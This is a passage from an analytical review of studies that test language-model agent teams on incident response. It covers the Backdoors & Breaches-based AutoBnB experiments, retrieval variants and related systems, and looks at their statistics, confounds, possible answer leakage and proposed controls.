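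If two teams play the same deals, the evaluator can compare them deal by deal. Deals that both teams win or both lose don't show which team is better, so McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results, uses only the deals on which the outcomes differ. Suppose again that the true win rates are 70% and 60%. If the better team alone wins 15% of deals and the weaker team alone wins 5%, they get the same result on the other 80%, and about 155 deals are enough for 80% power. If they get the same result on only 70% of deals, the number rises to about 234. If the two teams' results are unrelated, sharing deals barely reduces the number needed. A pilot run can show how often the teams get the same result, and so how many deals the full experiment needs.

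Liu's 2025 rerun shared the cards between teams in this way, but the description of the set-up does not mention the dice. Sharing the rolls as well should make the teams' results more similar and further reduce the number of deals needed. The simplest way is to store ten rolls with each deal, one per turn, so that two teams that play the same procedure on turn 3 get the same total. Setting one seed at the start is less reliable because, if the program uses a single stream of random numbers for everything, an inject drawn in one team's game uses up a number and later rolls in that game no longer match the other team's. Injects and the choice between two matching cards should have their own stored random numbers.

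The agents themselves are also a source of chance. Liu ran GPT-4o at a temperature of 1, which leaves considerable randomness in its choice of words, so the same team may pick different procedures when it replays a deal. Playing each deal several times averages out some of this variation, but it can't replace new deals. Repeating the same 20 deals 100 times would measure very precisely how a team does on those 20, but not how it does across the 3,780 attacks the core deck allows. To get a confidence interval for the whole deck, the evaluator should average each team's results within each deal, then treat the deals, not the games, as the independent observations.

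## Assigning roles and choosing a team structure

Human incident response teams divide the work because no analyst knows every system or has time to read every log. Agents that run on one language model all have the same knowledge, so dividing the work among them has to help in some other way. Discussing the incident might lead the agents to consider more options, or each agent might do better on a narrower task.

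### Eight teams built from one model

Each of AutoBnB's six original teams has five defenders. Liu varied how the teams reach decisions and whether their members specialise. A centralised team has a leader who directs the others, a decentralised team decides by consensus, and a hybrid team mixes experts with beginners. Each type has a "homogeneous" version of generalists and a "heterogeneous" version of specialists. In 2025, Liu and Anwar renamed the hybrid teams "hierarchical" and added two argumentative teams, whose members all have instructions to disagree.

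| Team | Generalist version | Specialist version |
|---|---|---|
| Centralised | A leader and four team members | A leader and experts in endpoints, network traffic, logs and behaviour, and deception and containment |
| Decentralised | Five team members | The same four experts and an incident response expert |
| Hybrid | Three experts and two beginners | Endpoint, network and log experts and two beginners |
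| Argumentative | Five team members who challenge one another | Five specialists who challenge one another |

The defenders differ only in their prompts. The program gives each one the same template, filled in with the name of its role and its responsibilities. A network expert therefore has no data or tools that a generalist lacks, and a beginner is the same GPT-4o with instructions to show limited knowledge and rely on others.

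The specialists' instructions recommend particular procedures, which may matter more than the job titles. Liu and Anwar published the role definitions for the argumentative teams, whose specialists have the same areas of expertise as those on the ordinary teams. The endpoint expert recommends Endpoint Analysis and Endpoint Security Protection Analysis, and the network expert recommends Network Threat Hunting and Firewall Log Review. The five specialists name ten of the twelve procedures, but none recommends Server Analysis, which revealed the attackers' way in during both the North Face and the Cock.li games. The incident response expert suggests only Memory Analysis and Crisis Management, and the winning teams in the paper's four published games played neither. A specialist team could therefore lose because its instructions recommend the wrong procedures, whether or not specialisation itself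 helps.

Some comparisons between teams change two things at once. The specialist centralised team has a leader instead of an incident response expert, so comparing it with the specialist decentralised team can't separate the effect of adding a leader from the effect of removing the expert. The shared template also has no voting rule, so the captain has to judge when a team without a leader has agreed.

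The argumentative roles each add one responsibility. A generalist must "respectfully challenge peer suggestions", and the log expert must offer opposing interpretations of the data. The generalist is also told to support the team leader, although this team has no leader. That instruction may be harmless, but it could encourage agents to defer to whoever speaks first.

### The 2024 results

Each team played 20 games in Liu's 2024 experiment. The last column, calculated from the published counts, leaves out the games that ended as penetration tests and the invalid runs.

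| Team | Wins | Losses | Pentests | Invalid | Wins in finished games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist centralised | 14 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 14 of 15 (93%) |
| Specialist centralised | 13 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 13 of 16 (81%) |
| Generalist decentralised | 13 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 13 of 14 (93%) |
| Specialist decentralised | 12 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 12 of 15 (80%) |
| Generalist hybrid | 14 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 14 of 17 (82%) |
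| Specialist hybrid | 13 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 13 of 14 (93%) |
| **All teams** | **79** | **12** | **13** | **16** | **79 of 91 (87%)** |

Liu attributes the two scores of 14 to clear leadership and streamlined communication, and adds that experts in the hybrid team helped the beginners. Liu also suggests that specialists found it harder to reach consensus because they saw the problem from different perspectives.

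The differences are too small to support this reading. Generalists won 41 of their 60 games and specialists 38. Centralised and hybrid teams each won 27 of 40, and decentralised teams 25. The best and worst teams were two wins apart, and two identical teams that each win 65% of their games would differ by at least that much about 60% of the time. The six scores are in fact unusually close, since six identical teams playing independent games would all finish within two wins of one another only about 4% of the time. Shared deals may explain this, because several teams can lose on the same hard deal.

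Counting only finished games changes the ranking. The generalist decentralised team, which has no leader, moves almost level with the generalist centralised team, and the generalist hybrid team drops from joint first to fourth. Both ways of counting can bias the comparison. A struggling team plays more turns, so it has more chances to draw the card that ends the game as a pentest, and leaving out pentests therefore removes some games it might have lost. The generalist decentralised team also had five invalid runs. Counting all five as defeats would make its record 13 wins in 19 games, or 68%.

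An evaluator can avoid the first problem by removing the pentest card from the deck. Evaluators need to repeat invalid runs with the same deal and publish what went wrong. Unlike a software crash, which is not evidence about the team, a discussion so long that the program stops may result from the team's structure.

### Bad choices and bad dice

Liu blames all 12 defeats on the teams' mistakes, but none of the explanations includes the die rolls or the full list of procedures played. The teams lost 13% of their finished games. Even a team that made perfect choices would lose 3% to 17% of its games, depending on the modifiers, so bad rolls alone could explain a loss rate of this size. The agents surely made some bad choices, but the explanations don't show which defeats those choices caused.

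Some of the explanations are also inconsistent with each other. Four teams lost on seed 7. Liu attributes one of these losses to a failure to adapt to insider threats and another to a failure to consider an entry point such as a compromised outside partner. These correspond to two different initial compromise cards, Insider Threat and Trusted Relationship, but a game has only one. Either the same seed did not always produce the same cards in 2024, or at least one explanation describes the attack loosely. In the paper, Liu attributes the generalist decentralised team's only loss to ineffective log analysis, but a poster by Liu about the same experiment gives the team's weakness as slow decision-making and overuse of standard procedures.

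A code referee's record of every turn would separate bad luck from bad choices. It is bad luck when a procedure matches a hidden card but the roll fails, and a bad choice when the procedure matches no card, even if a failed roll hides the mismatch. The Cock.li game shows how misleading the result alone can be. Only four of its ten rolls passed, and each of the four revealed a card. On the last turn the team rolled 14, with a modifier of 3. If it had rolled 7 or less, it would have lost despite finding a card with every successful roll, and someone writing about the game afterwards could easily have blamed its strategy.

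### A fall from 66% to 27%

The ranking changed when Liu reran the experiment for the 2025 conference version. According to Liu's slides, the generalist decentralised and specialist hybrid teams each won 36% of their games, the highest rate, while the centralised teams won 24% to 32%. This time Liu credits decentralised teams with more balanced decision-making. But the gap between 24% and 36% is three games out of 25, so, like the earlier gap, it doesn't need an explanation.

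In August 2025, Liu and Anwar ran 30 games with each of the eight teams. The results without document retrieval are the ones to compare with those from 2024. The win counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Team | 2024, 20 games | August 2025, 30 games |
|---|---|---|
| Generalist centralised | 14 (70%) | 6 (20%) |
| Specialist centralised | 13 (65%) | 9 (30%) |
| Generalist decentralised | 13 (65%) | 10 (33%) |
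| Specialist decentralised | 12 (60%) | 8 (27%) |
| Generalist hybrid | 14 (70%) | 7 (23%) |
| Specialist hybrid | 13 (65%) | 9 (30%) |
| **The six original teams** | **79 of 120 (66%)** | **49 of 180 (27%)** |
| Generalist argumentative | – | 7 (23%) |
| Specialist argumentative | – | 9 (30%) |

The generalist centralised team went from joint first to last, and specialists now did slightly better than generalists. When instructed to argue, the generalist decentralised team won three fewer games and the specialist version won one more. The best and worst of the eight teams are 13 points apart, but eight identical teams playing independent games would have an average gap of about 23 points. None of the three experiments gives good evidence that any structure is better than another.

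The fall in the overall win rate is much too large to be chance, and GPT-4o was the base model both times. Several parts of the set-up changed:

- The deck grew from 32 to 46 attack cards, and from 11 procedures to 12.
- Liu and Anwar left out the injects.
- They lowered the temperature from 1 to 0.7.
- The published turn sequence no longer includes a cooldown.

Temperature is unlikely to be the main cause, because Liu's 2025 rerun kept it at 1 and its win rates were already low. Dropping the cooldown should have made the game easier. Some injects, such as Give the Defenders a Random Procedure Card, probably help the defenders, but a ten-turn game draws only about one inject on average, so their effect would have to be very large to matter this much. The new cards may have made the August games harder.

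The captain is another likely cause of the fall. The 2024 instructions allowed the captain to give hints, whereas the captain in the conference version gives no strategic advice. The 2024 teams also won 87% of their finished games, more than the 83% that perfect choices would achieve without modifiers. Agents that had never seen the detection lists should not do so well unless they remember the published deck or the captain helps them. An evaluator could test this by running the same team with the old captain and the new one, changing nothing else. If the captain accounts for most of the fall, about 24 games with each would probably be enough to show it.

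Changes to the set-up moved the win rate by 39 points, while the largest gap between team structures in any experiment was 13 points. A win rate such as 70% therefore depends on the particular deck, captain and rules as much as on the team. In their own paper, Anwar and Liu cite the later figure of up to 36% for AutoBnB's performance.

### Dividing the work by task

AutoBnB's agents all do the same job, which is to discuss the next card. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *IRCopilot*, gave agents different jobs. Their system investigates compromised practice computers through four components, each a separate conversation with the same underlying model:

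1. The Planner keeps a tree of tasks, marks each as completed or still to do, and chooses the next one.
2. The Generator turns that task into detailed steps and commands for the computer's operating system. A human expert carries them out without adding any ideas.
3. The Analyst studies the output and adds new leads to the tree.
4. The Reflector checks the other components' work for invented facts and missed details, and can send the Planner back to think again.

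The IRCopilot experiment, unlike the AutoBnB ones, includes the same model working alone. The benchmark has 12 machines and 130 sub-tasks, such as finding the attacker's address. GPT-4o alone completed 94 sub-tasks (72%), while IRCopilot with GPT-4o completed 128 (98%) when its results for each machine are added up. IRCopilot did better on nine machines and equally well on the other three, a far more consistent advantage than any AutoBnB team had.

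With components removed one at a time, the system completed only 55 of 128 sub-tasks without the Planner and 62 without the Analyst, far fewer than GPT-4o alone. Without the Generator it completed 90. For the version without the Reflector, the paper gives both 85.94% and "90/128", which don't agree. The percentage corresponds to 110 sub-tasks, which fits the paper's statement that this version still beat GPT-4o alone. These results show that a badly divided team can do worse than a single model. But the low scores don't measure what planning contributes in general, because the remaining components were designed to rely on the missing Planner.

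The experiment doesn't show that separate agents caused the improvement, because IRCopilot also adds 257 lines of prompts, a written record of progress and more calls to the model. A single agent with the same task tree and instructions to check its work might have done nearly as well. The advantage also shrinks with stronger models. IRCopilot completed 50% more sub-tasks than GPT-4 alone but only 14% more than o1 alone, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering. This is partly because o1 completed 113 of the 130 sub-tasks without IRCopilot, which left little room for improvement. o1 may also do some of the Planner's work by itself.

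Averaged over the 12 machines, GPT-4o spent 99 seconds generating text when it worked alone and 177 seconds in IRCopilot, which makes extra calls. With o1 instead of GPT-4o, IRCopilot completed one more sub-task but cost about eight times as much ($3.63 per machine instead of $0.44).

Lin and colleagues also tried the GPT-4o version five times on each of 35 practice machines and counted a machine as solved if at least one attempt succeeded. It solved 28 machines (80%) by that standard, but only 118 of the 175 attempts in the published tables (67%) succeeded. The researchers justify the standard on the grounds that several practitioners usually work on the same case and only one has to succeed. But responders to a real incident would have no training platform to confirm the correct answer, so they would have to work out which of five conflicting accounts to believe.

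### A planner and an executor

*Towards Hierarchical Cyber Defense with Large Language Models* (Doppalapudi, Bastian and Shah, 2026) uses only two roles, a planner and an executor, to defend simulated networks of 15, 100 and 1,010 machines against a scripted attacker that tries to disrupt a server. Every five steps, the planner chooses which subnet, or section of the network, to defend. At each step, the executor places a decoy there, isolates a machine or does nothing.

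A language model can play either role, and so can a program trained by reinforcement learning, which learns from rewards over many practice attacks. The researchers trained the reinforcement learning programs separately for each network size but gave the language models no special training. The table shows the share of steps on the largest network in which the attacker took over another machine or achieved its final goal.

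| Planner | Executor | Another machine taken over | Final goal achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning | 17.95% | 15.20% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Reinforcement learning | 11.75% | 9.25% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.3-70B | 1.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen3-32B | Reinforcement learning | 11.75% | 9.25% |
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-32B | 1.15% | 0.10% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | 17.00% | 14.10% |

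Doppalapudi and colleagues conclude that a good planner is of limited use without a good executor. The large drop when a capable model takes over both roles supports this, although three different planners, Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B, oddly produced identical figures. The three may have chosen the same subnets, or the executor may have behaved the same way whatever they chose. In the second case, the experiment could hardly detect better planning. On the smallest network, replacing the trained planner with Llama-3.3-70B raised the attacker's rate of final success from 1.22% to 16.45%, perhaps because the executor had learned to work with a different planner. The researchers did not test a trained planner with a language model as executor, which they name as future work.

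Cybersecurity training did not reliably help. Trendyol-Cybersecurity-70B did well in both roles on the smallest network but let the attacker achieve its goal on 11.60% of steps on the largest. Foundation-Sec-8B, a much smaller security model, kept that figure to 0.85%.

There are reasons to be cautious about these results. Each combination ran for 20 episodes of 100 steps, all with the same random seed. Over those 2,000 steps, one step is worth 0.05 percentage points, but several of the reinforcement learning baseline's figures, including 1.22%, are not multiples of 0.05, so it seems to have run for a different number of steps. The results also don't include how often the defenders isolated healthy machines, so a defender that disconnects machines freely could look excellent. Finally, the experiment didn't test a single language model choosing from all the actions at once, so it can't show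 whether splitting the decision in two helps.

### One human among agents

In Anwar and Liu's AgentBnB, a human player can replace any defender in AutoBnB's six original team structures. Code in the player's browser handles the dice, cooldowns and injects. The agents increase their help in eight steps, from waiting for the player to think to giving the full solution. A separate chat offers tutoring based on a searchable collection of security web pages.

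The pilot study cannot show whether such a mixed team investigates better than a human or agents alone. Each of the four students played about five turns, half the usual maximum, and the study had no control group and reports no win rates. On a scale of 1 to 5, the students rated their likelihood of using the agent version to prepare for a job interview at 4.25, compared with 2.25 for only the cards. But they did not use the physical cards in the study, and the questionnaire told them that the card game needs a group and a human facilitator. A student preparing alone would naturally prefer the version that needs neither. One of the four failed the attention check, and all four answered all three quiz questions correctly, so the quiz could not distinguish between them.

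An evaluation of mixed teams would need to test the human alone, the agents alone and the two together on comparable deals. The agents would also need different instructions from those given to a tutor, because holding back what they know so that a learner can work it out would make them poor colleagues in an emergency.

### Testing whether a team helps

As a control, a single defender should play the same deals as any team. A single defender is a realistic alternative to a team, since *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* describes a system in which one fairly small model handles perception, reasoning, planning and action. But a team of five also makes more calls to the model, and extra attempts can help even without teamwork. In a second control, five copies of the model receive the same information and each choose a procedure without conferring, and the one most of them choose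 is played. If this vote wins as often as the team, discussion has not improved the team's win rate.

Tests of specialist teams need their own control, such as a team of generalists who each get the full list of procedures that the specialists' prompts recommend. If these generalists do as well as the specialists, the specialists' advantage came from the list and not from the division into roles. Team size is also worth varying. In the tests on Liu's slides, decentralised teams of generalists did best with three or four members and worse with five or six, which Liu puts down to the effort of coordination.

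Using several different models would give a team members with different knowledge, but the team would then have to outperform its best member, which may be difficult. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* reports that teams of language models consistently did worse than their most expert member, by up to 41.1% on machine learning benchmarks, even when they were told who the expert was. The agents tended to compromise between expert and non-expert views, and did so more in larger teams. In Backdoors & Breaches, such a team could play a procedure that everyone finds acceptable instead of the expert's better choice.

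## Giving agents outside knowledge without giving them the answers

Agents running on the same model share gaps in knowledge. Documents could fill some of them, much as human responders look up an unfamiliar attack during an investigation. Liu and Anwar's AutoBnB-RAG added document retrieval to AutoBnB, and win rates rose sharply. The reason is harder to determine, because a document that describes the traces an attack leaves may also reveal which card the defenders should play.

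### From a failed attempt to three passages

The search takes place between turns:

1. The defenders play a procedure, and the turn reveals no card.
2. The code that checks detections prompts the captain to search, using "relevant scenario keywords".
3. The captain writes a short query.
4. A retrieval agent, which takes no part in the discussion, runs the query and returns the three passages that match it best.
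5. The captain passes the results to the defenders, who can use them on later turns.

Before any game, the program cuts every document into passages of up to 5,000 characters (about 800 words), with neighbouring passages overlapping by 500 characters. A separate model converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and later does the same with the query. The program then picks the passages whose numbers are closest to the query's. A search for "stolen passwords tried on a website" can therefore find a page about credential stuffing that never uses those words.

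Liu and Anwar say the search follows a failed roll, but in their four published games it ran after all 18 turns that revealed nothing, including one with a successful roll, and after none of the 16 turns that revealed a card. Teams that roll badly therefore get more search results to read.

When a team chooses a good procedure but fails the roll, its best plan is often to try the same procedure again when the rules allow. The Cock.li team, for example, won by playing Endpoint Security Protection Analysis for a third time after two failed rolls. A retrieved passage on another topic could distract a team from retrying. On a poster about the experiment, Liu and Anwar report "fewer repeated failed actions" with retrieval, but they give no figures. Fewer repeats would be an improvement only if the failed procedures matched none of the hidden cards.

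### Web pages and invented news stories

The first collection, RAG-Wiki, contains 125 web pages. Of these, 67 come from Wikipedia, 27 from security blogs and vendors, and nine from MITRE's ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. The rest come from Microsoft, government agencies and other sites. Liu and Anwar picked pages related to the game's attack and procedure cards, so the collection is much easier to search than the open web, where most pages would be irrelevant.

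The second collection, RAG-News, contains 100 invented news stories. The prompt for each story contains a list of attack cards, a list of procedure cards and instructions to write a report about a security team that starts without knowing the attack, tries various procedures, fails with some and uncovers one stage at a time. The story has to explain how each procedure helps or fails to identify a specific threat. The prompt even mentions the +3 modifier for established procedures. The researchers checked a sample of the stories by hand for narrative quality and realistic investigative logic.

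Each of the eight teams played 30 games without retrieval and 30 with each collection. The win counts, totals and margins of error here were calculated from the published percentages.

| Team | No retrieval | Web pages | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist centralised | 6 (20%) | 15 (50%) | 18 (60%) |
| Specialist centralised | 9 (30%) | 13 (43%) | 19 (63%) |
| Generalist decentralised | 10 (33%) | 12 (40%) | 13 (43%) |
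| Specialist decentralised | 8 (27%) | 15 (50%) | 15 (50%) |
| Generalist hybrid | 7 (23%) | 12 (40%) | 13 (43%) |
| Specialist hybrid | 9 (30%) | 11 (37%) | 21 (70%) |
| Generalist argumentative | 7 (23%) | 13 (43%) | 14 (47%) |
| Specialist argumentative | 9 (30%) | 14 (47%) | 16 (53%) |
| **All teams, of 240 games** | **65 (27%)** | **105 (44%)** | **129 (54%)** |

### Which gains are larger than chance

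If retrieval made no difference, a gap as large as the 40 wins separating web pages from no retrieval would occur less than once in 5,000 experiments. The 95% confidence interval for the gain is 8 to 25 percentage points with web pages and 18 to 35 with stories. Every team improved with both collections.

These intervals treat all 240 games in a condition as independent. If the eight teams shared the same 30 deals, and each condition used different ones, an easy set of deals could have raised all eight teams' scores in that condition. But even if the margins of error were 50% wider, both gains would stay above zero. The ten-point lead of stories over web pages is less certain, because its interval runs from 1 to 19 points and the same widening would make it include zero.

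The evidence that retrieval helped some teams more than others is weaker still. With 30 games per condition, each team's gain has a margin of error of about 24 points either way. Even if retrieval helped all eight teams equally, the largest and smallest measured gains would differ by about 35 points on average by chance. The measured gap was smaller than that, at 23 points with web pages and 30 with stories.

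Liu and Anwar conclude in their slides that centralised and hierarchical (hybrid) teams benefited most. With web pages, however, those four teams gained 20 wins in total, the same as the other four. With stories, they gained 40 and the others gained 24, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The specialist hybrid team had the best result in the experiment, but its 21 wins are consistent with a true win rate anywhere from 52% to 83%.

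Liu and Anwar also varied the search settings for the generalist centralised team. With one, three and five passages per query, the team won 47%, 50% and 47% of games with web pages, and 60%, 60% and 63% with stories. Cutting the passages to 1,000 characters lowered its win rate with web pages from 50% to 33% but raised it with stories from 60% to 63%. If each figure comes from 30 games, these differences could all be due to chance.

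The researchers think the results suggest that retrieval needs no precise tuning. A single passage may contain all the help a team needs. But the results would look much the same if the benefit came mainly from the captain's choice of topic.

### A referee who writes the query

The captain, which knows all four hidden cards, also writes the query. Suppose the last hidden card is Registry Keys for Persistence, which describes attackers keeping their access by changing the Windows registry, a database of settings. The captain might search for "signs of changes to the Windows registry". The defenders would then learn where to look from the topic alone, even though the results would be accurate, public information and nobody would have named the card.

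The published instructions don't rule this out. They bar the captain from including card names or direct clues in the opening scenario, but set no such limit on queries. The phrase "relevant scenario keywords" is ambiguous because Liu and Anwar also call the four secret cards the "hidden scenario", so a captain could reasonably take keywords from the cards.

The North Face game contains a possible example. Liu and Anwar report that after SIEM Log Analysis revealed nothing on turn 2, a search "surfaced evidence of credential stuffing". The team played Server Analysis next and revealed the Credential Stuffing card. A document collection holds no logs from the company in the game, so the search presumably returned passages about credential stuffing elsewhere. The captain may have picked the topic innocently, from an opening story about suspicious logins to customer accounts, or taken it from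 the card. The text of the query would help show which, but the published table records only that a search took place.

The team perhaps should not have needed the search. Black Hills Information Security's *Credential Stuffing*, a support page for the card, lists SIEM Log Analysis as a detection. If that list applied, the passing roll on turn 2 would have revealed the card at once. But the page seems to describe a later deck, because it also lists Cloud Event Log Analysis, which AutoBnB-RAG does not include. The referee may therefore have correctly followed an older list. How much credit retrieval deserves in this game depends on which list applied.

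### Stories that resemble solved games

Liu and Anwar used different combinations of attack and procedure cards for the stories and the games to minimize overlap. This prevents a story from describing the exact attack in a game, but this was already unlikely because the deck allows 15,288 attacks. With 100 stories, only about one random game in 150 would repeat an attack from a story.

The safeguard does not address overlap in individual cards. Each card has the same detection list in every combination, so if User and Entity Behavior Analytics exposes an internal password spray in one story, that lesson applies to every game with the Internal Password Spray card, whatever the other three cards are. If each story used one random card of each type, a typical persistence card would appear in about seven stories and a C2 card in about 14. All 46 attack cards would almost certainly appear at least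 once.

How closely the stories match the answer key depends on what the prompt contained. The published template has a slot for the attack cards, which the researchers could have filled with just the card names or with the full text. The full text includes the detection list, so stories written from it could repeat the correct answers. A model given only the names would have to guess which procedures work, and some of its guesses would be wrong under the rules.

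The stories may also save the defenders a step. A web page about password spraying might advise a responder to look for failed logins spread across many accounts, and the defenders then have to work out which procedure card represents that search. A story can include the card's name. Liu and Anwar attribute the better results with stories to narrative context. That may be right, but the procedure names could have helped too.

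Agents that can search the open web can find the answers more directly. The publisher's support pages, including Black Hills Information Security's *External Password Spray*, print the full detection lists. Evaluators should block these pages and check that no document collection includes a copy from a security blog.

### Replaying three breaches

Liu and Anwar replayed the breaches at The North Face, Cock.li and Gluestack, choosing four cards to represent each attack. The generalist centralised team played with a news collection split into 1,000-character passages. It won all three published games, but made moves that break the published cooldown rule. They conclude that AutoBnB-RAG "can effectively reconstruct complex multi-stage attacks", but the public accounts of the breaches support only some of the cards.

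| Breach | Cards that fit the public accounts | Cards without support in them |
|---|---|---|
| The North Face | Credential Stuffing | Internal Password Spray, New User Added |
| Cock.li | Web Server Compromise | Local Privilege Escalation, Registry Keys for Persistence |
| Gluestack | Supply Chain Attack, Malware Injection Into Client Software | Weaponizing Active Directory, Gmail/Tumblr/Salesforce/Twitter as C2 |

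The two remaining cards, HTTPS as Exfil for The North Face and HTTP as Exfil for Cock.li, are plausible for attacks on websites, but the accounts do not specify how the data left.

The Record's *Nearly 3,000 North Face website customer accounts breached as retail incidents continue* describes an attack on The North Face's public website. The attacker tried passwords stolen in other breaches and got into 2,861 people's accounts, which contained details such as names, addresses and past purchases. The article doesn't mention a newly created user or a compromised machine inside the organisation, which an internal password spray needs.

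At Cock.li, the intruder exploited the webmail program Roundcube and took two database tables with records of about 1,023,800 users. CyberInsider's *Data breach at Cock.li email service exposed over 1 million user records* reports that a hacker claimed to have used a flaw that lets outsiders run code on the server. Cock.li instead pointed to an older SQL injection flaw, which lets an attacker run database commands through the website, but did not confirm it. An attacker using SQL injection might copy the tables without gaining further privileges or installing anything. TechRadar's *Top email hosting provider Cock.li hacked* reports that the administrators said the breach did not expose passwords or emails.

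The Gluestack game conflicts with the maintainers' findings. Kumar and Aggarwal (2025) report in *React Native ARIA & gluestack-ui Security Incident Report* that an attacker used a maintainer's leaked access token to publish malicious versions of 17 software packages. The malware contacted dedicated control servers at two internet addresses, whereas the card in the game has attackers hide their commands in popular services such as Gmail. They found no confirmed compromise of users' systems, let alone an attack on Active Directory. Their report appeared in September, too late for the replay, but SecurityWeek's *React Native Aria Packages Backdoored in Supply Chain Attack* had already quoted the maintainers as saying they expected no such compromises.

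The researchers probably made some of these additions because the game requires one card of each type, even when only one or two stages of a breach are publicly known. The agents then uncovered these added cards, and a captain who knew the cards confirmed each find. Reconstructing a real breach would mean starting from its evidence and working out the sequence of events that investigators later established.

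Three wins are also a small sample. The same team won 60% of its ordinary games with stories, and at that rate it would win three in a row 22% of the time. Without matching games that leave out retrieval, the replays can't show whether the documents helped. In the Gluestack game, the team searched only twice, both times after revealing its first card. A stronger test would have an outsider choose the cards from public accounts, leave unknown stages out of the game, and repeat each replay many times with and without retrieval.

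### Separating knowledge from leakage

Practitioners wrote the detection lists, so accurate knowledge of an attack will often match them. No filter can therefore remove every answer from a collection without also removing some useful knowledge. An evaluator can instead add test conditions that each block one way the answers could reach the agent, using the same card deals and dice rolls in every condition.

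To test the captain's influence, the evaluator should have the query written by a defender or by a separate model that sees only the shared transcript. The program should post the passages unedited, so that the captain cannot select or emphasise parts of them. If the win rate falls back towards 27%, the captain's knowledge probably accounted for much of the gain, though the new queries may also be worse. The evaluator can check which explanation fits better by counting how often the captain's original queries mention a hidden technique that nobody had raised in the chat. This count uses saved transcripts, so it requires no extra games.

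Besides supplying knowledge, retrieval adds another message from the captain and, with three full passages, up to about 2,500 words of text. A condition with irrelevant passages of equal length would measure the effect of these additions. Those passages need to come from outside the story collection, for example from articles about gardening, because even a story about the wrong attack shows the defenders which procedures reveal which cards.

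One control for the stories is to replace the names of cards with descriptions of the work, such as comparing each account's logins with its usual pattern. The defenders would then have to work out which procedure each description refers to, but they could still learn from the stories which procedures detect which attacks. To prevent that, the evaluator can generate stories from half of the attack cards and play games only with the other half. Any gain would then have to come from something more general, such as a better sense of how to run an investigation.

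A harsher test would give agents stories in which the wrong procedures succeed. Agents that copy the stories should then do worse than they would with no retrieval, while those that understand the attacks should sometimes reject the bad advice.

Another condition should give the defenders the detection lists for all 46 attack cards without telling them which four are in play. This would estimate how much a perfect answer key helps these agents. If they won 56% of games with the lists, compared with 54% with the stories, then the stories were almost as useful as the key. A win rate of 85% with the lists would suggest that the stories supplied at most part of the key's information.

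These tests need only one team structure, since structure has made no clear difference so far. Even without shared deals, about 50 games per condition would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in win rate from 54% to 27%, which would erase the whole gain from stories. Detecting the smaller difference between the win rates with stories (54%) and with web pages (44%) would take about 390 games per condition.

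## Scoring the decisions as well as the outcome

A record of every turn lets an evaluator score a team's decisions as well as its wins. Outside card games, an agent can stop an attack and still do serious damage by shutting down healthy machines, so scoring decisions matters most there.

### Scoring a card choice before the roll

Two simple measures can score a team's decisions in Backdoors & Breaches. The match rate is the share of turns on which the chosen procedure could reveal a card still hidden. The choice gap is the chance of a reveal with the best available procedure, minus the chance with the one the team chose. Code can calculate both from the detection lists, modifiers and cooldowns, and neither depends on the roll.

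Suppose Internal Password Spray is the last hidden card. Of the three procedures that detect it, SIEM Log Analysis is established in this game (a 65% chance), while User and Entity Behavior Analytics and Cyber Deception are ordinary (50%). The end of the game might look like this:

| Turn | Procedure chosen | Chance of a reveal | Best available | Gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | SIEM Log Analysis | 65% | 65% | 0 | Roll fails |
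| 2 | Firewall Log Review | 0% | 50% | 50 | Roll passes, nothing revealed |
| 3 | User and Entity Behavior Analytics | 50% | 50% | 0 | Roll fails |
| 4 | Cyber Deception | 50% | 50% | 0 | Card revealed |

The match rate is 75% and the average gap is 12.5 percentage points. The team's rolls passed on its only poor choice and failed on two of its good ones. From turn 2, the best available chance of success is 50% because SIEM Log Analysis is on cooldown.

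In the published North Face game, for example, the team opened with User and Entity Behavior Analytics as an established procedure and revealed Internal Password Spray. That choice had a 65% chance, the highest any procedure can have, so the gap was zero whatever the other three cards were. It would still have been zero if the roll had failed.

Each game includes up to ten such decisions, so these measures may distinguish two teams in fewer games than the win rate does. But the decisions in one game are related, because a team that misreads the opening story may repeat the mistake on every turn, so each deal still counts as one independent observation.

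Both measures also use hindsight. Suppose that, given the story, the last card is equally likely to be Internal Password Spray, whose three detections are all now ordinary, or a card that only Endpoint Analysis detects. If Endpoint Analysis is established, it has a 32.5% chance of a reveal, compared with 25% for each of the other three procedures, so it is the right choice on the evidence. But if the card turns out to be Internal Password Spray, that choice is recorded as a mismatch with a gap of 50 points. Such cases should roughly even out between teams that play many of the same deals. To judge a single decision, the evaluator needs a gap based on what the defenders could have known. The rule-based player's calculation comes close, although it leaves out the story.

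Neither measure accounts for how a choice affects later turns. A program could estimate this by simulating the rest of the game after each possible choice and comparing the chances of winning. The worst consequence of a bad choice would still be a lost game, since the card game's rules don't penalize defenders for actions such as isolating a server that the accounts department needs.

### A score for written advice

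Agents outside a card game often give their recommendations in free text, so there is no detection list to check them against. Drammeh (2025), in *Multi-Agent LLM Orchestration Achieves Deterministic, High-Quality Decision Support for Incident Response*, proposes a decision-quality score for such text:

*DQ* = 0.40*V* + 0.30*S* + 0.30*R*

*V* is validity, the share of recommended actions that are technically feasible. *S* is specificity, which a program scores by searching for version numbers, commands and service names. *R* is correctness, which depends on how many words of the known solution appear in the recommendation. Each score ranges from 0 to 1, and Drammeh calls advice "actionable" if the total exceeds 0.5.

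All 348 trials use the same incident, in which a login service starts failing because of a software update, not an attack. The solution is to go back to version 2.3.0 and check the database connections. In 116 trials, a simulated human baseline takes about two minutes and recommends nothing. In another 116, TinyLlama, a model with about a billion parameters, acts as a single agent and answers one prompt. In the remaining 116, it acts as three agents, answering one prompt each as a diagnostician, a planner and a risk assessor, in that order. The average score is 0.403 for the single agent and 0.692 for the three agents.

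Both systems had perfect validity in every trial, so validity added 0.40 to every score without distinguishing between them. Those points also make the 0.5 threshold easy to reach. Under the published rules, "restart payment-service" would score 0.60, although the payment service has nothing to do with the incident. Drammeh's example of good advice, to roll the login service back to version 2.3.0 with a particular command, would score 0.85 by itself. The opposite advice, "Do not rollback auth-service deployment to v2.3.0", would score 0.925 because it shares more words with the correct solution.

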